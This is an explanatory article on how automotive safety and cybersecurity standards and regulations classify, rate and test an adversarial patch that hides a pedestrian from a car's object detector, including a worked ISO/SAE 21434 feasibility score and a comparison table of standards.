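*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a common vocabulary for classifying attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A patch that hides a pedestrian is an evasion attack on the system's integrity, and an attacker who prepared it on a surrogate model has black-box knowledge. The document imposes no duties, but a maker can use its categories to check a threat analysis for gaps.

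### One pedestrian in a patterned jacket

Suppose a pedestrian wearing a jacket with an adversarial patch steps into the road, the detector misses them, and the car doesn't brake. ISO 26262 is of little help here because it covers hazards caused by malfunctions, and nothing in the car has malfunctioned.

Whether ISO 21448 or ISO/SAE 21434 applies depends on why the patch is there. If the wearer bought the jacket to avoid surveillance cameras and wasn't thinking about cars, the missed detection is a weakness of the detector, which ISO 21448 covers. If someone designed the patch to cause a crash, it falls under ISO/SAE 21434, because ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. The image and the missed detection are identical in both cases, so a manufacturer with separate safety and security teams has to make sure that neither team leaves the problem to the other.

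An annex to ISO/SAE 21434 gives an example of how to rate an attack's feasibility. The example assigns points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that the attacker needs, and a lower total means an easier attack. Suppose an adversarial patch takes an expert (6 points) up to a month (4) to make, with public information, unlimited access to the street and ordinary equipment (0 each). The total of 10 rates as "high" feasibility. If the attacker also needs confidential details of the model (7), the total rises to 17, or "medium". The rating can therefore depend on whether a black-box transfer attack works, because such an attack doesn't need those details.

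These points measure the effort needed to develop and carry out an attack, but not how often the finished attack succeeds. Nearly all the printed attacks failed in the road tests of production cars, and an assessor would have to account for this by assuming that a working attack takes more time or knowledge. The maker then combines the attack's feasibility with the severity of the harm and decides whether to reduce the risk or accept it.

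| Document | Does it cover this miss? | Evidence it would call for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Not directly, for a car | For other high-risk systems, measures against adversarial examples |
| UN Regulation 155 | By implication, if deliberate | A risk assessment, a suitable protection and tests of it |
| UN Regulation 185 | By implication, for automated driving once in force | A safety case that covers the scenario, and monitoring after sale |
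| ISO 26262 | Only if a malfunction contributes | Analysis and tests of faults |
| ISO 21448 | If nobody intended an attack | Tests with unusual clothing, and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | If deliberate | A threat analysis with attack routes, feasibility and a decision on the risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The AI model's contribution | Suitable training and test data, robustness results and a safety argument |
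| NIST taxonomy | Classifies it only | None |

For deliberate attacks, convincing evidence would include physical tests with patches adapted to the car's defences, and figures for how often the system misses objects at different distances. None of these documents prescribes this specific test.

### Why is there no pass mark?

For the most critical functions, ISO 26262 gives a hardware target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours. Engineers can estimate this rate because components wear out and fail at random. An adversarial patch has no comparable rate, since it may never appear or may appear at the same crossing every day. A threshold for attacks would have to apply to a specified attack, such as a patch of a given size at given distances, and a car that met it could still fail against a different pattern.

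The UN rules on automated driving rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a meeting report quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. This approach lets a manufacturer respond to new attacks without waiting for a new regulation, but it makes different manufacturers' claims hard to compare.

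Regulation 155 allows minimum performance levels to be set outside its text. Before an approval authority grants its first approval under the methods it has chosen, it must upload those methods and its minimum performance levels to a shared database. Other authorities then have 14 days to comment. If the authorities can't resolve a disagreement, a UN working party has to agree on a common interpretation that all of them must follow. A common test for adversarial patches could develop this way without a change to the regulation.
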